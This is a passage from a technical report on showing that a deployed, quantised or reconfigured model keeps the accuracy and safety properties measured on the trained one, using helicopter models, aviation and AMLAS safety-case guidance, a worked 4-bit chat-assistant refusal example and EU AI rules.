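Valot and colleagues wrote their descriptions in ONNX, a common format for exchanging models. ONNX defines the mathematics of each operation but sometimes omits critical details. It doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its number format.

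Moving the models from Keras to the target processor took several steps, and each could introduce a mistake. The team exported each model to ONNX and then had to adjust the file, because the programs that turn ONNX into C code support only some of its operations. Two of these programs, onnx2c and ACETONE, could handle the load model. Neither supported the recurrent layers in the weight estimator, which carry information from one time step to the next, so the team rebuilt that model by hand in Scade, a tool for safety-critical software. The team compiled the code with optimisation switched off and ran it on an NXP T1042, a processor for embedded systems.

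### The error budget

The team wanted to avoid two expensive ways of showing that the onboard model is as good as the trained one. One is to repeat every test on the target computer and correct any failures. The other is to reproduce the training framework's arithmetic exactly, which the manufacturer would have to redo for each new version of the framework.

Valot and colleagues instead define semantics preservation. A deployed model preserves the semantics of the trained one if it implements the model description and still meets every limit that the trained model met, even if it returns different numbers.

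For each input *i*, let *y*ᵢ be the true value, *t*ᵢ the trained model's output and *d*ᵢ the deployed model's output. Let *M* be a measure of error and *R* its limit. The engineer looks for a margin *g* and a tolerance *ε* such that

if *M*(trained) ≤ *R* − *g*, and |*d*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every input, then *M*(deployed) ≤ *R*

The margin *g* is the error budget, the part of the requirement that the trained model leaves unused so that the deployed model can differ from it. When a higher score is better, the trained model has to reach *R* + *g* instead.

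The simplest useful case is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the output and the true value. The deployed model's error on any input is at most the trained model's error plus the difference between the two outputs:

|*d*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ| ≤ |*t*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ| + |*d*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ| ≤ |*t*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ| + *ε*

Averaging over all inputs shows that the mean absolute error can rise by no more than *ε*, so *g* = *ε*. The weight estimator's limit is 0.07 and the trained model's error is 0.053, which leaves a tolerance of 0.017. (These figures are in the model's own output units, which the paper doesn't convert to kilograms.)

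The deployed model has to meet all its limits at once, so the smallest tolerance applies. The weight estimator has eight measures, including these six:

| Measure | Trained model | Limit | Tolerance *ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | at most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | at most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | at most 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Bias (average signed error) | −0.017 | at most 0.03 either way | 0.012 |
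| Mean absolute percentage error | 0.079 | at most 0.09 | 0.009 |
| *R*² | 0.841 | at least 0.83 | 0.008 |

*R*² compares the model's squared errors with the natural variation in the true values, and a perfect model scores 1:

*R*² = 1 − mean squared error / variance of *y*

Write *δ*ᵢ for the trained model's error and *e*ᵢ for the difference that deployment adds. The deployed model's mean squared error is then

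mean (*δ*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ)² = mean *δ*ᵢ² + mean *e*ᵢ² + 2 × mean (*e*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ)

The team takes *ε*² as the upper limit for the second term and 2*ε*|bias| for the third, so *R*² can fall by at most (*ε*² + 2*ε*|bias|) / variance of *y*. The available margin is 0.841 − 0.83, or 0.011. The table doesn't give the variance, but the formula for *R*² implies about 0.005 / 0.159, or 0.031. With a bias of 0.017, the tolerance has to satisfy

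*ε*² + 0.034*ε* ≤ 0.011 × 0.031

which gives an *ε* of about 0.008, as in the table.

The percentage error might be the stricter limit for some inputs. Its tolerance of 0.009 allows a difference of 0.9% of the output, which is less than 0.008 when the output is below about 0.89.

In a budget like this, errors from training and deployment use up the same margin. If the trained model had scored exactly 0.83, *ε* would be zero and the onboard model would have to match it exactly. A more accurate trained model would allow coarser arithmetic. The tolerance also applies to each output separately, so a large change on one input can't cancel out an opposite change on another, as it can in an average refusal rate.

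### When rounding makes the model's own errors worse

The limit for *R*² is flawed because its third term uses the bias. This works if deployment shifts every output by the same amount, or if the rounding errors are unrelated to the model's own errors, but it fails if rounding tends to move outputs further from the truth.

Suppose a model is 0.05 too high on one input and 0.05 too low on another. Its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 0.0025. If rounding moves each output 0.01 further from the correct value, the mean squared error rises to 0.06², or 0.0036. The team's formula gives a maximum of 0.0025 + 0.01², or 0.0026.

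A safe version uses the mean absolute error in place of the bias, because the average of *e*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ can never exceed *ε* times that error. This reduces the tolerance to about 0.003 for both models, from 0.008 for the weight estimator and from the published 0.015 for the load model. Rounding errors are unlikely to produce this worst case in practice, but a guarantee has to cover it.

### Four levels of replication

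How much the two models differ depends partly on how much the model description specifies. Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of specification, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What the description specifies | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | the mathematical formulas | the number format |
| SL1 | the number format, and what happens when a value is out of range | the order of operations |
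| SL2 | the order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximation used for functions such as exp | how the hardware carries out each operation |
| SL3 | the hardware operations, compiler behaviour and rounding rule | nothing: the outputs are bit-identical |

At SL1, for example, the description must specify the result of 127 + 1 in INT8, whose largest value is 127. SL2 is needed because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. This dependence also made replies vary at temperature zero.

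Two programs with the same order of operations can still give different results. Some processors can calculate *x* × *y* + *z* in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. A processor may also hold a value at extra precision and round it only when the compiled code moves it to memory. The fault that dropped Claude's most probable token began with a compiler's choice of this kind.

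Matching the trained model at a higher level leaves a smaller difference, so it uses less of the error budget. It also takes more work, and SL3 ties the manufacturer to a particular compiler and chip. An error budget lets a team stop at the lowest level that keeps the difference within *ε*.

### Results for each number format

The team compared the outputs of the trained and deployed models on 4,288 test samples for the weight estimator and 2,000 for the load model. The table gives the largest difference on any sample and the team's verdict.

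| Format and processor | Weight estimator (*ε* = 0.008) | Load model (*ε* = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, T1042 | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| FP32, Intel server | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| INT16, Intel server | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| FP16, Intel server | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| INT14, Intel server | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| BF16, Intel server | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
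| INT12, Intel server | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| INT10, Intel server | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

Changing the processor made almost no difference. In FP32, the T1042's largest difference was more than 10,000 times smaller than the weight estimator's tolerance, and more than 4,000 times smaller than the stricter tolerance of 0.003. The flaw in the *R*² formula therefore doesn't affect the verdict on the only configurations that ran on the embedded processor.

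The number format mattered far more, and its effect was hard to predict from the number of bits. INT16, FP16 and BF16 all use 16 bits, but the weight estimator's largest difference was 50 times as large with BF16 as with INT16. For numbers of the same size, BF16's rounding steps are eight times as large as FP16's.

Two of the verdicts on the load model don't match the printed figures. The team marks BF16 and INT14 as failures with differences of 0.01, although the tolerance is 0.015, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the team truncated the figures instead of rounding them, 0.01 could mean a difference as large as 0.0199, which might explain the verdicts. Both formats would fail the stricter tolerance of 0.003 either way. The printed figures don't show whether the weight estimator in FP16 meets that stricter tolerance, because its largest difference is also printed as 0.003.

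A format that exceeds the tolerance may still meet the original requirements. The budget allows for every output being off by *ε*, but BF16 might have changed one output by 0.02 and thousands of others only slightly. The team could have checked this by calculating *R*² and the other measures for each rejected format, but it reports only how much the outputs changed.

The reduced-precision formats also ran only on an Intel server. If Airbus wanted to use INT16 on the T1042, someone would have to repeat the comparison there, because the result in the table comes from a different configuration.

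### What the test samples can't prove

The main weakness of the results is that the team checked the tolerance on a data set and didn't prove it for all inputs. An unusual combination of measurements could produce a larger rounding error than any of the test samples did.

The rule from the section on refusals gives an upper limit on the share of inputs that exceed the tolerance. With no violations in 4,288 samples, that limit is about 0.07% at 95% confidence. For the load model's 2,000 samples, it is 0.15%. If the weight estimator ran once a second, a rate of 0.07% would mean about two and a half violations an hour. The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and represent real flights. Measurements taken moments apart on the same flight are not independent, so the true limit could be higher.

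Using the same test set for both stages also removes much of the method's advantage. An engineer who has the true values can calculate the deployed model's mean absolute error directly, without a tolerance. The tolerance is useful when the true values are missing, because checking it takes only the inputs and the two models' outputs. A manufacturer could run both models on years of recorded flights, even if nobody knew the helicopter's exact weight at each moment.

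Valot and colleagues acknowledge they used the test set for simplicity. They suggest that later work could prove that the tolerance holds, or that the model description could include a limit on the probability of exceeding it. A probability limit might need its own way of sampling inputs, because a set chosen to test accuracy may contain few of the inputs that cause large rounding errors.

### Guarantees for quantised classifiers

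When a model chooses between classes, a small numerical difference matters only if it changes the choice. Valot and colleagues move the class scores by different values of *ε* and record the worst accuracy that could result. Suppose a classifier gets 930 of 1,000 test images right and must get at least 900. If each score moves by at most *ε*, a choice can change only when the gap between the top two scores is no more than 2*ε*. If 30 of the correct answers have a gap of 0.1 or less, the tolerance can be 0.05, because at least 900 answers will stay correct.

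The same calculation for a language model would cover only the next token, not the rest of the reply.

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) presents a method that covers every possible input to a classifier. Its program, CoMPAQt, calculates an upper bound on a quantised network's confidence across all the inputs on which that network and the original might choose different classes. Any answer with a confidence above the bound must therefore match the original's. The system sends all other answers for correction.

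The researchers illustrate the problem with a tiny network that has two classes, A and B. Given an input of 0.7, the original network scores A at 0 and B at 0.01, so it chooses B. Rounding to four bits raises A's score to 0.07, so the quantised network chooses A with a lead of 0.06. Given 0.8, both networks choose A, and the quantised network scores A at 0.13 and B at 0.01, a lead of 0.12. If 0.06 were the quantised network's largest lead on any input where the two networks disagree, the system could accept its answer at 0.8 without running the original.

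The bound is hard to calculate because rounding turns each smooth part of the network into a series of steps, up to 256 at eight bits. CoMPAQt replaces many of these steps with a simpler region that contains them all. The resulting bound can be higher than necessary, so the system sometimes corrects an answer that already matches, but it never accepts one that doesn't.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested two kinds of correction. The first reruns the input on versions with more bits until an answer is certain to match the original network's. This guaranteed agreement on every input and took 3.8 times less computation than the original, on average. Ordinary quantised networks took 1.4 times less computation than this method, but they didn't always agree with the original even on the test set. The second runs the input on several low-bit networks and warns the user if none of them gives a certain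 answer. It agreed with the original on 99.994% of test inputs.

The tests included ACAS-Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The corrected network reproduced the original's flight paths, while the ordinary quantised networks deviated by 65.83 miles. A small change in the network can lead to a large change in the flight path when each decision affects the aircraft's position at the next decision.

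CoMPAQt would not directly solve the problem for the helicopter models, because they return numbers rather than classes. It also guarantees only agreement with the original network, which may itself be wrong. Like SL0, the proof treats the original's arithmetic as exact, so it doesn't cover the original's rounding on a real processor. The test networks were small, and reasoning about every input becomes much harder as a network grows.

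### What aviation guidance asks for

The main guidance for conventional aircraft software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. As Valot and colleagues describe the practice, manufacturers verify software on the target computer unless they can justify relying on results from elsewhere. The guidance thus explicitly requires them to show that those results are representative of the target computer. A bit-identical copy of the model would meet this requirement, and the error budget is meant to offer a less demanding argument. Safety-case guidance for machine learning has a similar requirement, which the next section describes.

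EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives objectives for companies seeking approval. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers several differences between the trained model and the inference model, the version that runs on board.

| Objective | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| SA-01 | define the performance measures used in later tests |
| IMP-01 | write requirements for the implementation, including tolerances between the two models' outputs |
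| IMP-04 | identify every change made after training and check its effect |
| IMP-05 | develop the onboard software and hardware under suitable assurance processes |
| IMP-06 | verify that these changes have not harmed the properties the model must keep |
| IMP-07 | assess differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the inference model |
| IMP-08 | measure the inference model's performance on the test set and explain any change |

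IMP-07 doesn't apply if the company verifies all the model's properties on the target platform. A company that buys a model already verified on some platform still has to meet IMP-06 to IMP-08.

The guidance mentions quantisation by name. Under a separate objective, LM-06, companies are expected to assess its effect as part of training. But the guidance also allows changes to the arithmetic during implementation, such as using fixed-point numbers, if the model's behaviour stays within the agreed tolerances. Which process applies therefore depends on the tolerance. By the helicopter team's figures, developers could convert the weight estimator to INT14 during implementation, but converting it to INT12 would mean returning to the training stage.

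EASA doesn't set a numerical tolerance, so the company has to derive one from its own requirements. For the weight estimator, it could write:

"The deployed model, running in FP32 on the T1042 and built with the named compiler and options, shall give an output within 0.001 of the trained model's for every input in the test set and for 100,000 other inputs drawn at random from recorded flights. The trained model shall have a mean absolute error of at most 0.069 and an *R*² of at least 0.835 on the test set."

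With these numbers, the deployed model's mean absolute error on the test set can't exceed 0.07 and its *R*² can't fall below 0.83, even if all the rounding errors make the model's own errors worse. On the samples tested so far, the FP32 version on the T1042 would pass, but FP16 would fail. Valot and colleagues think IMP-08 may be too narrow because it covers only the test set, and the additional flights address this.

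This kind of requirement is harder to meet on the hardware that runs large language models. EASA writes that existing guidance doesn't account for some features of GPUs, including timing that can vary between runs, and that GPUs will need their own guidance.

None of the machine-learning documents is a finished rule yet. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would write the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In an overview for a conference of regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal but not a second. The agency also released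 a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, and EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August.

The industry standard behind the W-shaped process is also late. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing it with SAE International, its American counterpart, as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to American regulators, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. According to Valot and colleagues, the draft covers only systems whose failure would have minor or major consequences, not hazardous or catastrophic consequences, for which aviation demands the strongest evidence.

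## A requirements review worked through with safety-case guidance

Like aircraft manufacturers, some other developers have to argue that results from one computer hold on another. Standards and regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control often require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. Suppose a carmaker claims that its software detects people in camera images with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and offers as evidence a score of 0.95 on test images. The argument explains why the score supports the claim. It depends on the further claims that the test images resemble what the car will encounter and that the software works the same way in the car as it did in the test.

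*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), explains how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds healthcare considerations to AMLAS, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses it in a complete safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. A gap in AMLAS could therefore carry over into many other safety cases.

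### Where AMLAS deals with the test platform

AMLAS has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the first stage, developers describe the component and its inputs. In a cancer-screening example, Hawkins and colleagues say developers must define which types and configurations of X-ray machine are allowed, because performance may vary between them. The same reasoning would apply to the model's number format and the software that runs it, but the example covers only the X-ray machines.

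Stage 2 turns the system's safety needs into requirements for the model. These must always cover performance and robustness. A performance requirement might be to locate an object to within 5 pixels. Robustness means performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, such as images taken in poor light. Quantisation doesn't fit this definition because it changes the model, not the input. So a developer could write thorough robustness requirements for fog, glare and faulty sensors without mentioning quantisation.

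Developers then validate the requirements (Activity 4 in AMLAS). The usual methods are simulation and expert review, in which specialists check that a component meeting the requirements would make the system safe. A reviewer could usefully ask at this stage which configuration each requirement applies to, but the description of the activity doesn't include that question.

The difference between test and use first appears explicitly in Stage 5, verification. Claim G5.3 states that the model meets a requirement on the test data, and three other claims support it:

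| Claim | What the developer has to show | Evidence that AMLAS names |
|---|---|---|
| G5.5 | the test results meet the requirement | test results |
| G5.9 | the test data are sufficient for the operating environment | verification log |
| G5.6 | the test platform is "sufficiently representative" of the operational platform | none |

Hawkins and colleagues write that claim G5.6 matters most when developers don't test on the target system. They require evidence for the claim, but add that it is "not developed further" in the guidance. They don't say what counts as representative, how to measure it or how large a difference a developer may accept.

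This can reasonably be defended, because AMLAS provides patterns that developers adapt to their own systems, and its notation lets authors leave a claim open when the support depends on the system. A pattern for both cars and hospitals can't specify a tolerance for each. But it could still list the kinds of difference to look for, just as AMLAS lists relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance for developers to consider in their data.

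At Stage 6, deployment, developers must check any assumptions they made about the target hardware, and they repeat the stage for every later update. The guidance gives the example of a chip too slow for a large neural network. A chip that is fast enough but rounds differently would pass a check for speed. Developers also test the integrated system on the real target "wherever possible", though the guidance allows simulation because testing on the target is often impractical. These tests use scenarios such as changing lanes or stopping at a red light. They can show that the parts work together, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 inputs would probably not appear unless the developer ran thousands of tests.

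### The 2025 version

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is a revised, peer-reviewed account of AMLAS. It still includes G5.6 without developing it. The companion guidance, *Verification of the learned model* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson), doesn't develop it either. It calls for tests that cover all the operating conditions of the intended use, but doesn't discuss how the test computer may differ from the operational one.

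The main improvement is in Stage 6, where developers now log their assumptions about the deployment hardware, sensors and software libraries, and check the real platform against that log. A new claim, G6.2, states that any variation from those assumptions doesn't compromise the safety requirements.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a road-sign detector. Its developers train it in TensorFlow, but the car's computer needs TensorFlow Lite, a lighter version that quantises the weights. Quantisation may make the detector worse, so the developers rerun the verification on the deployment hardware. The test platform is then the operational one, so the problem of G5.6 doesn't arise. The example is hypothetical, so it includes no figures for how much the detector's performance changed.

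The paper accepts some weaker evidence. For a newer version of a software library, it suggests enough verification to assure backwards compatibility. If a developer takes that to mean only that old programs still run, the new version could add numbers in a different order and change the results. Elsewhere in the example, the developers accept images from a different camera because its resolution is identical and its performance is "comparable", but a reviewer would want to see the performance figures.

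The paper also notes that AMLAS is mainly for traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, and not for large language models. Applying G5.6 to a chat assistant therefore goes beyond its main purpose, but the test platform still has to be justified.

### How the car and space industries handle it

ISO 26262 is a functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and Part 6 covers software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) quotes requirement 9.4.6 of that part, which states that the environment for testing software units "shall correspond as closely as possible to the target environment". Developers who test in a different environment must analyse the differences in the code and the environment, and use that analysis to specify additional tests in the target environment.

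This gives developers a clearer procedure than G5.6, because each difference they identify can lead to a test. A developer who moved from 16-bit to 4-bit weights couldn't simply write that the effect should be small. However, the requirement applies to units, the small pieces of a program that developers test separately, and doesn't limit how much the results may differ.

The clause number depends on the edition. The 2018 paper appeared in August, so it presumably uses the numbering of the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011). Verifysoft, which sells testing tools, numbers the same requirement 9.4.5 on its page *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles* but doesn't name the edition. Anyone citing the requirement in a safety case should check its number and wording in the edition that applies to the project.

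The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes standards for European space projects, discusses quantisation directly. In these projects, a model trained on the ground may have to run on a small onboard computer. Under the handbook, a model that has been quantised or otherwise optimised after training "can go again through all the evaluation and test steps". Developers first check whether any loss of performance is acceptable, then repeat the other tests, and can test the model once more on the final hardware.

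If the optimised model performs badly, ECSS suggests another optimisation method or training that prepares the model for rounding. If those don't help, developers can try a smaller model that may not need quantising, or retrain with more of the inputs that cause trouble.

The handbook is only advisory, and the word "can" leaves developers free to skip the repeat tests. It suggests testing on the final hardware because developers can't measure speed or power consumption anywhere else. Differences in rounding are another good reason, but the specific checks it lists for that hardware are compatibility, speed, memory and power. A team that ran only those checks could miss changes in the model's answers.

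### Filling in G5.6 for a 4-bit chat assistant

In this invented example, a company sells a chat assistant that runs on customers' laptops. Its safety requirement reads: "The assistant shall wrongly comply with no more than 0.1% of harmful requests drawn at random from the agreed set, shown at 95% confidence." The company has tested a 16-bit model on a server but ships a 4-bit build.

The 0.1% limit should follow from the harm a failure could cause. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive such a limit for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows at most once per 1,000 flight hours. Pai analyses what could cause that loss and assigns the sign detector a share of the allowance. Adjusted for flight length and the number of signs, that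 share becomes a limit of 2 failures in 10,000 flights.

Pai defines a model's failure rate as the total probability of the inputs that it gets wrong. This assumes that a fixed model always gives the same response to the same input, which isn't true of a chat assistant that samples its replies. For the assistant, let Pr(*x*) be the probability of request *x*, and *q*(*x*, *c*) the chance that the assistant wrongly complies with it in configuration *c*. The failure rate is then

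*P*(*c*) = Σₓ Pr(*x*) × *q*(*x*, *c*)

For this requirement, G5.6 amounts to the claim that *P* is not much higher in the deployed configuration than in the tested one.

The company supports the claim with two tests. In the first, the 16-bit model refuses all of 3,000 independent requests, so its failure rate is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. In the second, the 16-bit model and the 4-bit build both refuse all of another 3,000 requests. There are therefore no new failures, meaning requests that only the 4-bit build answers, so the rate of new failures is also at most 0.1% at 95% confidence.

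The 4-bit build can fail only on requests where the 16-bit model also fails or where there is a new failure. Its rate is therefore at most

0.1% + 0.1% = 0.2%

Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be only 90% confident that both hold. The requirement was 0.1% at 95% confidence, so the argument fails even though the company collected 9,000 replies with no failures. The 16-bit test used up the whole 0.1% and left no allowance for quantisation, whereas the helicopter team set aside an error budget for deployment.

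Calculating the two limits together could make better use of the same data. If *p* is the 16-bit model's failure rate and *d* is the rate of new failures, the chance of seeing no failures of either kind in two independent samples of 3,000 is about e^(−3,000(*p* + *d*)). This chance falls to 5% when *p* + *d* reaches 0.1%, so the combined limit would just satisfy the requirement.

But the company doesn't need this calculation. The second test already includes 3,000 replies from the 4-bit build, none of which complied, and those replies are enough on their own:

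| Illustration: argument | Replies | Limit on the 4-bit build's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two separate limits | 9,000 | 0.2% at 90% confidence |
| Calculate the two limits together | 9,000 | 0.1% at 95% confidence |
| Test only the 4-bit build | 3,000 | 0.1% at 95% confidence |

The other 6,000 replies came from a model that customers will never use, and they didn't lower the limit.

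An indirect argument makes more sense when the original test is hard to repeat, for example because experts spent months looking for ways around the model's refusals. It also suits models like those in the helicopters, where engineers can compare outputs without knowing the right answers. Either way, the original model has to do better than the requirement to leave room for new failures. The company might allow 0.05% for the 16-bit model's failures and 0.05% for new ones. A real comparison would also probably find some new failures, and just one in 3,000 pairs would raise the upper limit on their rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

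### What a reviewer should ask for

Testing the 4-bit build removes the difference in weights, but other differences may remain. A reviewer should first ask for the tested and deployed configurations side by side. Suppose the company ran the 4-bit build on a server:

| Illustration | Test | Use | Is the test at least as adverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit file | the same file | yes, if the checksums match |
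| Sampling | temperature 1, top-p 1 | temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | not for every request |
| Chip | server GPU | laptop processor | unknown |
| Reply limit | 256 tokens | 2,000 tokens | no |

The company needs a reason or a measurement for each difference, and the reviewer needs to know which way it is likely to shift the results. A test that is harsher than normal use may overstate the risk, which is usually acceptable in a safety case, but a milder one may hide failures. The reply limit is the clearest problem, because the assistant could open with warnings and give harmful instructions after token 256.

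The sampling settings are harder to judge, because lowering the temperature can reduce compliance on some requests and increase it on others. The simplest solution is to run the test with the settings and reply limit that customers have.

The company could check the chip's effect by comparing replies on both machines. Carmakers check their test environments in a similar way. ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* describes comparing a simulation's results with real-world experiments before relying on the simulation.

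But the comparison has to include enough requests to test the permitted failure rate. Even if 500 requests produced identical replies on the server and the laptop, up to 0.6% of requests could still produce different ones, which is six times the permitted rate. Most of the differing replies would probably still be refusals, but the comparison can't prove that. Running the full test on a laptop would be more convincing, and would take about 14 hours for 3,000 replies of 500 tokens each at 30 tokens a second.

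The reviewer should also ask how much margin is left for differences that the company can't remove. A test with 3,000 clean replies leaves none, because its upper limit on the failure rate is already the 0.1% allowed. With 6,000 clean replies, the upper limit would be 0.05%, which leaves a margin of 0.05 percentage points. The company would still have to show that the remaining differences add less than that.

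Finally, the safety case should list the changes that trigger a retest, such as a new weights file, program version, prompt template, default setting or supported chip. Not every change requires generating all 3,000 replies again. If the logits stay bit-for-bit identical on a varied set of requests after an update, the company could argue that the earlier results still apply. Otherwise, it would run the full test again.

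All of this has to be on record. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) names three priorities for an audit: repeatable results, traceability and a justification for everything the developer excluded. It also warns that unit tests can silently stand in for missing tests of the integrated system. Tests of a 16-bit model can hide missing tests of a 4-bit build in the same way, especially if the safety case calls both "the model".

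With these changes, the company could complete the claim as follows:

"G5.6: The company tested the 4-bit file with the stated checksum on each supported laptop model. It used the program version, prompt template, sampling settings and reply limit that customers have, and it knows of no other differences. It will repeat the test before it changes any of these items."

### When there are too many configurations to test

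Developers can object that nobody could feasibly test every configuration. If the company offered five weights files, four program versions and three temperatures on ten types of laptop, there would be 600 combinations. At 3,000 replies each, testing them all would require 1.8 million replies, or nearly a year of continuous running on one laptop.

The company could solve this by offering fewer configurations. With one file, one program version and fixed sampling settings, only the laptop type would vary, and the company could test all ten types in parallel in 14 hours. As with a cap on temperature, customers would lose some choice, and the company would have to control the software.

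Another option is to test only the worst configuration. This saves the most work, but the company has to know which one is worst. It can't assume that this is the one with the fewest bits and the highest temperature, because neither was always the least safe in the tests by Kharinaev and colleagues and by Larsen.

The company could also group configurations that it has shown to be equivalent and test one from each group. Bit-identical logits would be the strongest evidence of equivalence. If the company accepts small differences instead, it has to compare every configuration directly with the tested one, because small differences can add up. If A and B, B and C, and C and D each differ by 0.03 percentage points, A and D could differ by 0.09, almost the entire 0.1% limit.

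Developers of autonomous systems face a similar problem. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (2021) proposes running most tests in the cloud and repeating a smaller set on the real system. The smaller set has to trigger every normal transition in a model of the software's behaviour. The paper quotes DO-333, the aviation guidance on mathematical proofs of software, which states that tests on target hardware are "always required". A chat assistant has no such model, so the smaller set would have to be a random sample of requests. If 300 replies on a laptop showed no failures, the company could show only that the failure rate on the laptop is below 1%.

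If the requirement applies to the average across all customers, the company could choose a configuration at random for each test request, in proportion to how many customers use it. Then 3,000 replies without a failure would be enough for all 600 combinations together. But one configuration, used by 1% of customers, could comply with 5% of harmful requests while the others never failed. The average would then be 0.05%, within the limit, and the test would have a 22% chance of finding no failures. The requirement therefore has to state whether the 0.1% applies to the average or to every configuration.

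## What the rules for general-purpose AI ask about tested and deployed settings

A company that writes its own safety case can decide which configurations a limit covers, but lawmakers have to write one rule for many companies. The rules for general-purpose AI contain little about configuration. Aviation guidance explicitly requires manufacturers to justify relying on results from a different computer. Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 explicitly requires companies to justify relying on results from a different number format or different sampling settings, although both contain broader duties that could cover this.

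### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article doesn't mention number formats, sampling or batching, but its requirements apply to the system that customers receive. If a company declared the accuracy of a 16-bit model and sold a 4-bit build that scored 3 points lower, the declaration would be wrong.

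Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, is more specific. It requires providers to document part of the configuration by describing the hardware they intend the system to run on and giving the versions of relevant software. It doesn't explicitly require them to compare that hardware with the machines used for testing.

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The article doesn't specify which configuration they must test. If testing the deployed configuration became standard practice, the article could require it without being amended. Until then, a provider could argue that a test at full precision is enough.

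Most of the models in the quantisation experiments are too small for Article 55 to apply. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Llama 3.1 8B, with about 15 trillion training tokens, needed roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. People who make 4-bit copies of larger models probably have no duties under the article either. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and quantisation takes a tiny fraction of that.

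### The Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains in more detail how to comply with Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, so its commitments bind only companies that sign it. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

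The chapter applies to models, not to the products built on them, but signatories accept that a risk assessment should consider the surrounding system, other software and the computing resources available when the model runs. An appendix makes part of this a commitment by requiring evaluations to match the expected context of use, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act in several steps). Signatories must consider the products they plan and known uses of similar models.

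The duty to match evaluations to the expected context of use is explicit for tools and scaffolding. It doesn't name number formats or sampling settings, but a regulator could apply it to them. If a company plans to serve a model at four bits, a 16-bit evaluation arguably doesn't match that context. The company could answer that the clause's examples concern what a model can do with tools, and that rounding is an engineering detail. Given the experiments on refusals, that answer is hard to accept without testing the four-bit model.

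The same appendix requires evaluators to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can choose its temperature and repeat a request hundreds of times. The clause doesn't mention temperature, but an evaluation that generates one reply per prompt, using greedy decoding, would fall short of what such a person could do.

Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which must describe the versions they offer and how those versions differ in risk and safeguards. The clause doesn't make clear whether a quantised build counts as a version. If it does, the signatory has to describe it, but a signatory could instead treat the build as the same version running on cheaper hardware.

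A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, new tools, more computing power during use, and anything that makes earlier tests a poor guide to behaviour outside them. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report every six months even without such a change.

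Quantisation isn't among those examples, so the duty to retest depends on whether the change is material. A company may not know whether it is until it has run the test. Kadadekar found that quality is a poor guide to refusals, so a company that checked only quality could honestly believe that nothing material had changed.

### SB 53 and the NIST draft

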